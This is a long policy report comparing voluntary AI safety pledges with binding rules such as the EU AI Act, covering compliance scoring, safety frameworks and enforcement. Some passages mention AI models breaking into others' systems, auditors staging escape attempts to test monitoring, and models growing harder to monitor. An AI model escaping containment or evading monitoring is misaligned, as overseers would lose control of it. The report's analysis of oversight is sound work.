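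### Eight practices in five texts

In the table, a promise is firm if the signatories say they will do something specific enough to check. It is weak if the wording is advice, leaves the decision to the company, or describes a goal without the steps. Promises also count as weak if the Seoul signatories only repeated a White House heading as a "best practice", without the detail beneath it, or if they promised internal oversight but gave the board no role.

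| Practice | White House 2023 | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | White House 2026 | Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Firm: red-teaming for "all major public releases" | Weak: developers "should" test, particularly before release | Firm: companies assess risks before deployment | Weak: monitoring in training and deployment, with no test tied to release | Weak: "establishing a common framework for the evaluation" of models |
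| Independent evaluation | Firm: "internal and external red-teaming" | Weak: outside testing, in proportion to the risk | Weak: companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | Firm: an "external auditor or evaluator" checks the controls | Weak: developers make it easier |
| Incident reporting | Weak: "work toward information sharing" | Weak: "work towards" reporting incidents | Weak: repeats the White House heading | Absent | Weak: stronger early warning and reporting, with no deadline |
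| Security of model weights | Firm: restricted access and a programme to detect insider threats | Weak: developers "should" store weights securely | Weak: repeats the White House heading | Absent | Absent |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Firm: watermarks or provenance data for sound and images | Weak: "where technically feasible" | Weak: repeats the White House heading | Absent | Absent |
| Public reporting | Firm: a report for each significant release | Weak: developers "should" publish "meaningful information" | Firm: a published safety framework by February 2025 | Absent | Firm: developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
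| Capability thresholds | Absent | Absent | Firm: companies set thresholds for "intolerable" risk | Absent | Absent |
| Board oversight | Absent | Weak: governance policies, with no role for the board | Weak: internal accountability, with no role for the board | Firm: an independent board committee receives reports | Weak: stronger internal oversight |

Some of these marks are debatable. A company that reaffirmed at Seoul the White House commitment on model weights could reasonably call that a firm promise. The number of firm marks in a column is a poor measure of a text's value, because the Seoul promise on thresholds probably matters more for severe risks than the White House promise on watermarks.

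Testing and independent evaluation are the only practices that appear in all five columns. Incident reporting appears in four, but no text includes a firm promise to do it. This is a serious gap because both the White House accord and the Call for Control followed incidents in which models got into other people's systems.

The later texts leave out parts of the earlier ones. Neither 2026 text covers the marking of AI-generated content or the security of model weights, even though a stolen model is more dangerous the more capable it is. Only the Seoul text includes thresholds, so the accord has audits but no thresholds to trigger them. Olson argued in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* (2025) that the next step should have been clearer capability levels that would trigger further audits.

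### The history of one promise: independent evaluation

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and a small testing firm wants to examine it before release. Each pledge's usefulness to the firm depends on who may test the model, how much of it they can access, and who sees the results.

Under the 2023 White House commitments, a developer must use independent experts to help test its model, but it chooses the experts and sets the terms. It could give an outside testing firm two days with the finished chatbot or two months with a version that has no safety filters. The developer's public report on the model must include the results of adversarial testing, so outsiders should learn something about what the testing firm found, though probably not a working method for attacking a hospital's network.

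The Hiroshima code gives the outside testing firm a similar role in weaker language, and again gives it no right to a particular level of access. The main improvement came in 2025 with the Reporting Framework, which lets developers describe their outside testing, though the testing firm has no say in that description.

At Seoul, the companies added their home governments as possible evaluators. A signatory's risk assessments should consider results from independent evaluators, governments and other bodies "as appropriate". The signatory also promises to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its risks. A developer that turned away an outside testing firm could therefore keep this promise by saying publicly that it used no outside evaluators. The promise is easy to keep, but that disclosure would be useful to a hospital choosing between two suppliers.

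Companies agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to government testing, and some later signed agreements with individual institutes. But the Seoul commitments left the choice of evaluator to each company. Olson therefore overstates the Seoul text in writing that the Bletchley and Seoul summits secured specific commitments from large AI firms to test their systems with an international network of safety institutes.

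The 2026 White House accord changes what the outside auditor or evaluator examines. According to Business Standard, they assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. A testing firm hired by the developer for this job might spend little time measuring how well the model can hack, and instead stage an escape attempt to see whether the developer's monitoring detects it and how long someone takes to respond. Such tests are valuable, and the earlier texts barely cover them. But the firm would report to a committee of the company's board, with no public report.

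In the Paris Call, developers promise to make evaluation easier for qualified independent experts, according to ABC Color. Requiring qualifications is sensible for people who will handle a dangerous model, but whoever decides who qualifies could use the requirement to exclude a critic. Two months earlier, in the Call for Control, leaders had asked for evaluators to have enough access to assess risks. The Paris signatories cite that call, but the developers' promise is weaker, and BetaKit fairly describes it as permitting "some independent testing". Evaluation results would be more widely available than under the accord, because the signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive findings in a public repository.

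Over three years, the promise became more formal but not steadily stronger. The accord gives outsiders a permanent role in the safety system, and the Paris Call makes the public more likely to see their findings. None of the five texts sets a minimum level of access, which is probably the most important gap for the testing firm.

### What repetition achieves

Each new text can bring in companies that did not join the previous one. Of the 16 original Seoul signatories, nine had already made the White House commitments. For the other seven, including Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu, the Seoul promises on red-teaming and model weights were additional international pledges. The Paris Call also brought in five companies, half of its ten signatories, that had made neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs were among them.

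Repetition has also produced a shared list of practices. The 2023 White House text, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments all give developers the same basic advice to test their models, involve outsiders, protect the weights and publish what they can. Agreement among governments makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody knows what good practice is, but it doesn't prove that the advice is right, particularly when some of them copied it from one another.

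A shared list also saves work. Anthropic and OpenAI made the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, answered the OECD's questionnaire, and signed both the accord and the Paris Call. If one of them hires outside experts to red-team a model and publishes a good account of the results, it can use that account in several ways:

- as part of the public report that it promised the White House
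- as evidence that it follows its Seoul safety framework
- as a link in its answers to the OECD
- as background for the auditor it hires under the accord
- as an entry in the repository planned under the Paris Call

The OECD says its questionnaire aligns with related initiatives, including risk management frameworks and its own guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, which should make it easier for companies to reuse material. The same test results can support a report on one model at release, a safety framework and a yearly account of a whole organisation's practices, but the company still has to write each document separately.

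### What it costs

Pledges that copy an earlier list also copy its faults. Wang and colleagues note that the White House gave the same commitments to companies with very different businesses, so some firms that mostly don't develop models promised to protect model weights. They recommend writing commitments for a particular company or layer of the supply chain. The Paris Call's division of responsibility "according to role" is a step toward this. But it still puts Hugging Face, which mainly distributes other people's models, in the same agreement as OpenAI, and outsiders need to know which promises apply to which company.

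It is also unclear which pledge takes priority when two differ. When two treaties on the same subject conflict, the later one prevails by default between states that are party to both. AI pledges have no such rule. The White House commitments say when regulation will replace them, but not what happens when the same company makes a newer promise to the same government. Suppose an auditor finds a serious weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. The finding would go to the board committee under the accord, but it might also belong in the public repository under the Paris Call if it is not sensitive. Anthropic could keep both promises by reporting to the board first and publishing later, but neither text requires that order.

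Because of this uncertainty, a company could present the accord as its current safety pledge and stop mentioning its earlier promises on watermarks or model weights without withdrawing them. Few people would check the 2023 text. A sentence in the accord confirming that the earlier commitments still applied could have prevented this.

Governments can present familiar promises as new ones. The Star reported "fresh safety commitments" from the Seoul summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists red-teaming, security for model weights and published safety frameworks together as the summit's concrete commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already promised the first two at the White House ten months earlier, so only the frameworks were new for them.

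With the Paris Call, political leaders and companies endorsed the same text for the first time, with promises for both. In 2026, according to ABC Color, the French presidency described it as the first declaration to bring together company commitments in support of a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models. However, sixteen companies from several countries had already done something very similar at Seoul, and the Paris Call cites them.

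To make such claims easier to check, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a set of commitments, describing what they have done about each one. The report is partly meant to show whether the commitments changed anything or only described what the companies would have done anyway. Because pledges overlap, it would also need to say which promises a company had already made elsewhere, since OpenAI, for example, could otherwise take credit under five different texts for hiring one team of outside testers.

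## Have companies and governments kept their promises?

Companies have kept many of the promises that outsiders can check, but several leading developers have weakened their promise to stop, which could be the most expensive one to keep. Governments set up the safety institutes and produced the scientific report discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, but then seem to have let their plan for shared thresholds lapse. The evidence on companies is more detailed because researchers have scored them on each promise. The only regular scoring of G7 governments covers very few AI promises, and the recent ones are not about safety.

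### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They gave each company one point or zero on each of 30 indicators, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52% (53% in another version of the paper). OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

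The averages for the eight commitments vary widely:

| Commitment | Average | What lies behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Most companies without image or audio models got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but fewer published test results |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Any constructive step could earn a point |
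| Sharing information | 50% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented tests for every danger on the White House list |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
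| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

#### One indicator, step by step

One of the 30 indicators is the promise to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model. Wang and colleagues scored it as follows:

1. They took the wording from the commitment, which calls for a "robust insider threat detection program".
2. They set a criterion. The company must run such a programme for its models or AI services.
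3. They read the company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search engine to find more.
4. Two researchers scored the company separately, each giving a source and a quotation.
5. If the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the score. This happened with 117 of the 480 scores in the study.

Anthropic got the point because its safety framework indicates that it has an insider risk programme. The other 15 companies got zero.

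OpenAI scored zero because the researchers found no evidence of a programme. Their entry cites a 2024 news article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but they had decided in advance not to count press reports. A company that recruits such an investigator is probably doing at least some of what it promised.

#### What the scores can't show

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company could fully keep any of the other seven commitments, tell nobody and score zero on it. This is a particular problem for model weights, because describing how a company guards them could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security. Some disclosure is evidently possible, and the silent companies could probably have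 published more.

The zeros for weight security also mean different things for different companies. The researchers scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, although the commitment covers only unreleased weights. Palantir mostly doesn't develop models, so the paper's appendix gives it full marks on weight security, but the main table gives it zero. Counting Palantir's three points would raise the average from 16.7% to 22.9%, the figure in the results section of the published version. Neither average is a good measure of how well frontier developers protect their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google each earned one.

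Scores can also be too generous. Anthropic got a full score for marking AI-generated images and sound because it made no models that produce them. The companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platform prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

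Companies had promised to publish the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, but Amazon and Apple described their testing without giving the results. That looks like a broken promise, although either company could argue that its model wasn't powerful enough to be covered by the commitments.

An earlier check is some evidence that these results don't depend entirely on the scoring rules. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep their promises, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less progress on sharing information, reporting to the public and letting outsiders report flaws.

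### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine of the original 16 had done so by about that date, and xAI had published a draft. Magic, which joined later, also had a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes all eleven of these companies. It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

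The count then hardly moved. By December 2025 it had reached twelve of the 20 signatories, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

| Signatories | Framework published | No framework for severe risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
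| Four later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The six companies in the top right-hand cell committed one of the clearest breaches in the record. They had promised a specific product by a specific date, and ten months after that date they still had not delivered it. Inflection has the best excuse, since Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 and Inflection largely stopped trying to build frontier models. Mistral, by contrast, was still releasing new models, and it later signed the Paris Call.

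The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks companies' promises, used a stricter test than METR. It found that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the Seoul promise. Meta had a framework by then, but the two counts don't conflict, because METR records whether a document exists, while The Midas Project looked at whether it does everything the company had promised.

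xAI's draft shows why the difference matters. The company set itself a deadline for the final version and missed it, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported that May. It had published a final version by the end of the year.

#### What is in the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

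The researchers admit that these are harsh standards for a young field. Aviation had decades of crashes to learn from before it reached its current rules. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied its competitors' best practice on each point. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to a lack of known methods.

Their more serious finding is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept them. Suppose a company promises in its framework to apply "appropriate" safeguards once a model gives "significant" help with a cyberattack. If the model then helps a tester break into a practice network in an hour instead of a day, the company can decide that this help isn't significant without contradicting its framework. The Seoul signatories had promised thresholds so that a company couldn't decide such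 things after seeing the result.

### Disputed cases

#### Late and missing model reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. The company said the release was experimental. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through safety checks, including testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

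OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying that the model was not a frontier model and didn't need one. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety report the following month.

None of these companies missed a deadline, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets one for model reports. Google's explanation is still weak, because the public could use the model during those three weeks and an "experimental" label doesn't reduce the harm a dangerous capability can do. OpenAI's case is better, since the White House commitments never covered every release. But OpenAI itself decided that they didn't cover GPT-4.1, and without a report, outsiders had little evidence to check that decision.

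#### The promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

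OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions. If one careful company stops and three less careful ones continue, the public faces much the same danger, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. But every company can make this argument at the same time. When several developers are about equally advanced, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to pause, even though competition then gives them the most reason to cut corners.

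Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise is harder to decide. Companies may change their frameworks if they explain the change, and Anthropic published the new version. But the Seoul promise to stop makes no exception for competition. If a new model crossed Anthropic's threshold, no safeguard worked, and a rival was about to release something similar, Anthropic would have to stop under the Seoul promise but could continue under its new policy. It could reconcile the two only by arguing that a risk is tolerable when a rival is about to create it anyway, a reading the governments at Seoul are unlikely to have intended.

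Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got the three failing grades. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Axios noted that several reviewers share its concerns, so another panel might have graded less severely. DeepSeek never made the Seoul promises, so its grade doesn't show that it broke them. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because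 anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It said that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. A company that releases weights can still tell the public which capabilities would make it hold a model back. It has more reason to do so than competitors that keep their weights private, because it can't recall the weights after release.

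### What governments built

Governments promised less than companies did, and they delivered much of it. The safety institutes, the network that links them and the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley and Seoul all exist, most of them under new names.

| What governments set up | Original name | Current name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British institute, November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
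| American institute, announced November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Network of government testing bodies, launched November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Scientific report, interim version May 2024 | "State of the Science" report | International AI Safety Report |

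Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025 and narrowed the institutes' work towards security. The British government said its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both institutes still test frontier models, so the new names make the change look larger than it is, at least for testing that concerns weapons and cyberattacks.

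Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and France also have institutes or equivalent bodies. At the network's first meeting, which the United States hosted, members worked on synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment. According to Wang and colleagues, they also agreed on six principles for assessing risk, including transparency and reproducibility. Members have since run joint tests to find out why institutes get different results from the same model, the problem the leaders at Seoul had wanted the network to work on. The network has no authority over developers, and it depends on members that can lose interest or funding.

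The International AI Safety Report is the clearest success. States at Bletchley agreed to support a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, as Computer Weekly reported. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so a government can support it without changing what it does. But it gives officials in countries without an AI safety institute a common account of what the models can do.

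### What happened to the thresholds

The 27 states behind the Seoul ministerial statement planned to develop shared proposals on thresholds for the Paris summit, but they do not appear to have published any, then or since. The OECD consulted the public in 2024 on how such thresholds might work, but the states produced no agreed list of dangerous capabilities.

Later texts suggest the gap remained. In May 2026, G7 ministers were still only planning talks on comparing companies' risk levels, and in September 2026, the Call for Control cited no threshold that governments had already agreed on.

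Companies went ahead without them. When METR first studied the frameworks in August 2024, every one used capability thresholds that the company had chosen for itself.

Governments can say in their defence that they had described the proposals only as an ambition, and that the science was immature. The state of the science justified caution, but they could still have published a limited first proposal, perhaps covering only AI help with biological weapons, where several companies already had similar thresholds. A change of priorities probably better explains why they published nothing. France gave the Paris summit a broader agenda, and a new US administration took office three weeks before it opened.

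### The G7's compliance scores

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored G7 members on their summit promises every year since 1996. Its analysts, many of them students, choose about 20 promises from each summit and look for public evidence of what each member did. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages the scores of the seven states and the EU, then converts the average to a percentage, so that +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

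At Kananaskis in 2025, for example, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the EU each scored +1, and Japan and the United States scored 0. The average was +0.75, which converts to 88%.

Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assess three AI promises between them:

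| Summit | AI promise | Score | All 20 promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apulia, 2024 | AI that fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% | 92% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% | 80% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Use of AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | 80% |

By this measure, G7 members appear to keep most of their AI promises, and do slightly better on them than on their other promises. But the scale is generous. The group would score 50% if every member had only a half-finished programme. A promise to "sustain" investment is also easy to keep, because a government can comply by not cutting its existing budget.

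None of the three promises is about the safety of advanced models. The group can only choose from what leaders promise, and in 2025 leaders promised little on that subject. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the discussions at Kananaskis mostly left out the governance of leading models.

The sample is also very small. Scott writes in *G7 France* that AI accounted for over 85% of the G7's 33 technology promises in 2024 and just over 67% of its 70 in 2025. That is roughly 28 AI promises in 2024 and 47 in 2025, and the two reports tested three of them.

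*G7 France* reports that the group's broader figures for digital subjects, which include AI, were 97% for promises made in 2023 and 94% for 2024. For 2025, the figure was 83% by December, and the final scores published six months later average about 91%. None of these figures is evidence that governments have kept their promises on AI safety.

### What can the pledges take credit for?

A company that red-teamed its models before July 2023 and continued afterwards has kept its promise to the White House, but the promise may not have changed what the company did. Judging whether a pledge led to a practice requires knowing what companies and governments were doing before they made the pledge.

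| Practice | Before the relevant pledge | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside red-teaming | OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 | More companies described such tests, though few covered every listed danger |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | OpenAI opened a bounty programme in April 2023 | Anthropic began paying outsiders to find ways around its models' safeguards |
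| Forums for sharing safety information | Broader industry groups existed | Four signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and all 16 joined a US government consortium |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before Seoul | Nine more companies published one |
| Government testing of models | Britain had set up a taskforce on frontier AI in the spring of 2023 | Several countries opened institutes, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American one |

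The safety frameworks are the best evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. Stelling and colleagues write that twelve companies published frameworks "following" the Seoul summit, which slightly overstates the summit's influence, because METR dates the first framework to September 2023 and Google DeepMind's appeared a few days before the summit. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in the weeks around the pledge's February 2025 deadline. The pledge is the most plausible reason that six companies in three countries produced the same kind of document at the same time.

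The Seoul commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks, but the low scores for the frameworks' content are a reason to doubt that they made any model safer. A framework can still have an effect inside a company, because an employee worried about a release can point to what her employer has published.

The evidence that the White House commitments changed companies' behavior is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September scored about 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for. Having more time to improve is unlikely to explain the gap, since the groups signed only two months apart and both had at least 15 months before the scoring. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum also had the six highest scores,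 averaging 74%. Large companies with established safety teams would probably have done more, and published more about it, even without the commitments.

#### What a proper comparison would need

A proper study of a pledge's effect would score the same companies on the same indicators before and after the pledge, along with similar companies that never signed. If signatories rose from 40% to 60% and the others rose from 30% to 45%, the pledge would explain at most about five points of the signatories' 20-point gain, because the others gained 15 points without it. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, at the end of 2024.

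Finding non-signatories for the comparison is the hardest part, because nearly every leading Western developer has signed something. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments but joined the Chinese industry ones. A researcher could instead compare companies that signed at different times, for instance by checking whether Nvidia changed its practices soon after it joined the Seoul commitments or at the same time as everyone else.

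The study would also have to account for other pressures. Guidance from the EU Code of Practice and a Californian law on frontier models, both covered in METR's comparison of the frameworks, could each lead a company to publish a better framework. Large customers ask about safety before they buy, and a recent public failure gives a company reason to improve. Researchers would need some evidence from inside the companies as well. Public documents do not establish whether 15 of the 16 White House signatories have an insider threat programme. An auditor could confirm whether a programme exists without describing how it works.

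Five signatories of the Paris Call had made neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Scoring them now would provide a baseline, which nobody collected in 2023, for a second round of scoring in a year or two.

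## How do the pledges differ from binding law?

A company that breaks a pledge may lose its customers' trust or its place on the OECD's list, but no regulator can fine it unless it also breaks a law, such as one against misleading customers. The EU AI Act has the most detailed binding rules on general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. South Korea has a national law with much smaller fines, and the Council of Europe has written a treaty that puts duties on states.

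### What the EU AI Act requires of model developers

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company or other body that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider based outside the EU, such as an American or Chinese company, has the same duties as one based in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

These duties began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a company can have two models with different deadlines. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, lists what every provider of a general-purpose model must do:

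- write technical documentation for the model
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

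Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for providers of these models:

- evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks covered by the Act include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Most of this would be familiar to a company that had signed the White House commitments. The Act's largest addition is incident reporting, which signatories don't firmly promise in any of the main pledges. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required it for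 general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The duties are broad. Article 55 does not specify which tests a provider should run or how much cybersecurity is adequate. The Act also has no approval step, so a provider may release a model before the AI Office examines it.

### Four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The AI Office can now demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model, and the Commission can order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

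The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The 7% ceiling mentioned in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, not to breaches of the model duties.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the regulator's approach very cooperative until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which seems to be when the Commission publicly confirmed the requests.

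Mondaq distinguishes two sets. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some news reports merge the two, making it sound as if 30 companies were under investigation for unsafe models.

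In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Citing Euronews, Constantin adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it considered those documents insufficient. If that is right, it shows what legal powers add. A safety institute relying on a voluntary agreement can ask for more information, but it cannot fine a company that misleads it.

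In November the Commission asked both companies for further information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider or ordered one to withdraw a model by early December.

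### The EU Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from nearly a thousand stakeholders. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to providers whether or not they sign. A provider that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must show compliance by other means.

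| Position | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta |

Soares (2026) reports these positions in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, listing xAI under the name of its social network, X. Meta said in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has every duty in the Act, and xAI must still comply with the rules on transparency and copyright. A separate code on marking AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but signing it doesn't show that a company has agreed to anything about testing frontier models.

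The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and is much more specific than Article 55. A signatory writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk in advance, and sends it to the AI Office. It agrees to continue developing or offering a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This resembles the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments, and the company still sets its own limit, but a regulator now reads the framework and can ask why the company chose that limit.

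The code goes further on independent evaluation than any of the main pledges. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

The public may learn less from this system than from a well-kept pledge. In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish a report for every significant release, whereas the code has them send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some of this secrecy is justified because companies can give a regulator details that would help an attacker. But it leaves researchers and customers dependent on the AI Office to read the reports carefully.

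### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States and Israel signed on the first day, along with Britain, Norway and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in the first half of 2025.

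Signing does not yet bind a state to carry out the convention, though a signatory that has not ratified should avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify before the convention enters into force. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification came on 10 March, it would take effect on 1 July.

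No signatory had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention a year after it opened for signature, so at that point it bound nobody. The number of signatures is a poor guide to the convention's legal effect, especially because the United States signed under the Biden administration and the Trump administration has rejected international control of AI. The Council of Europe's treaty office publishes a current list of ratifications.

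The convention requires states to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to adopt measures on transparency, accountability and remedies for people whose rights are violated. It applies mainly to public authorities. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", which leaves a lot of room for a government that would rather not regulate its developers.

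The convention also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems but cannot fine anyone.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

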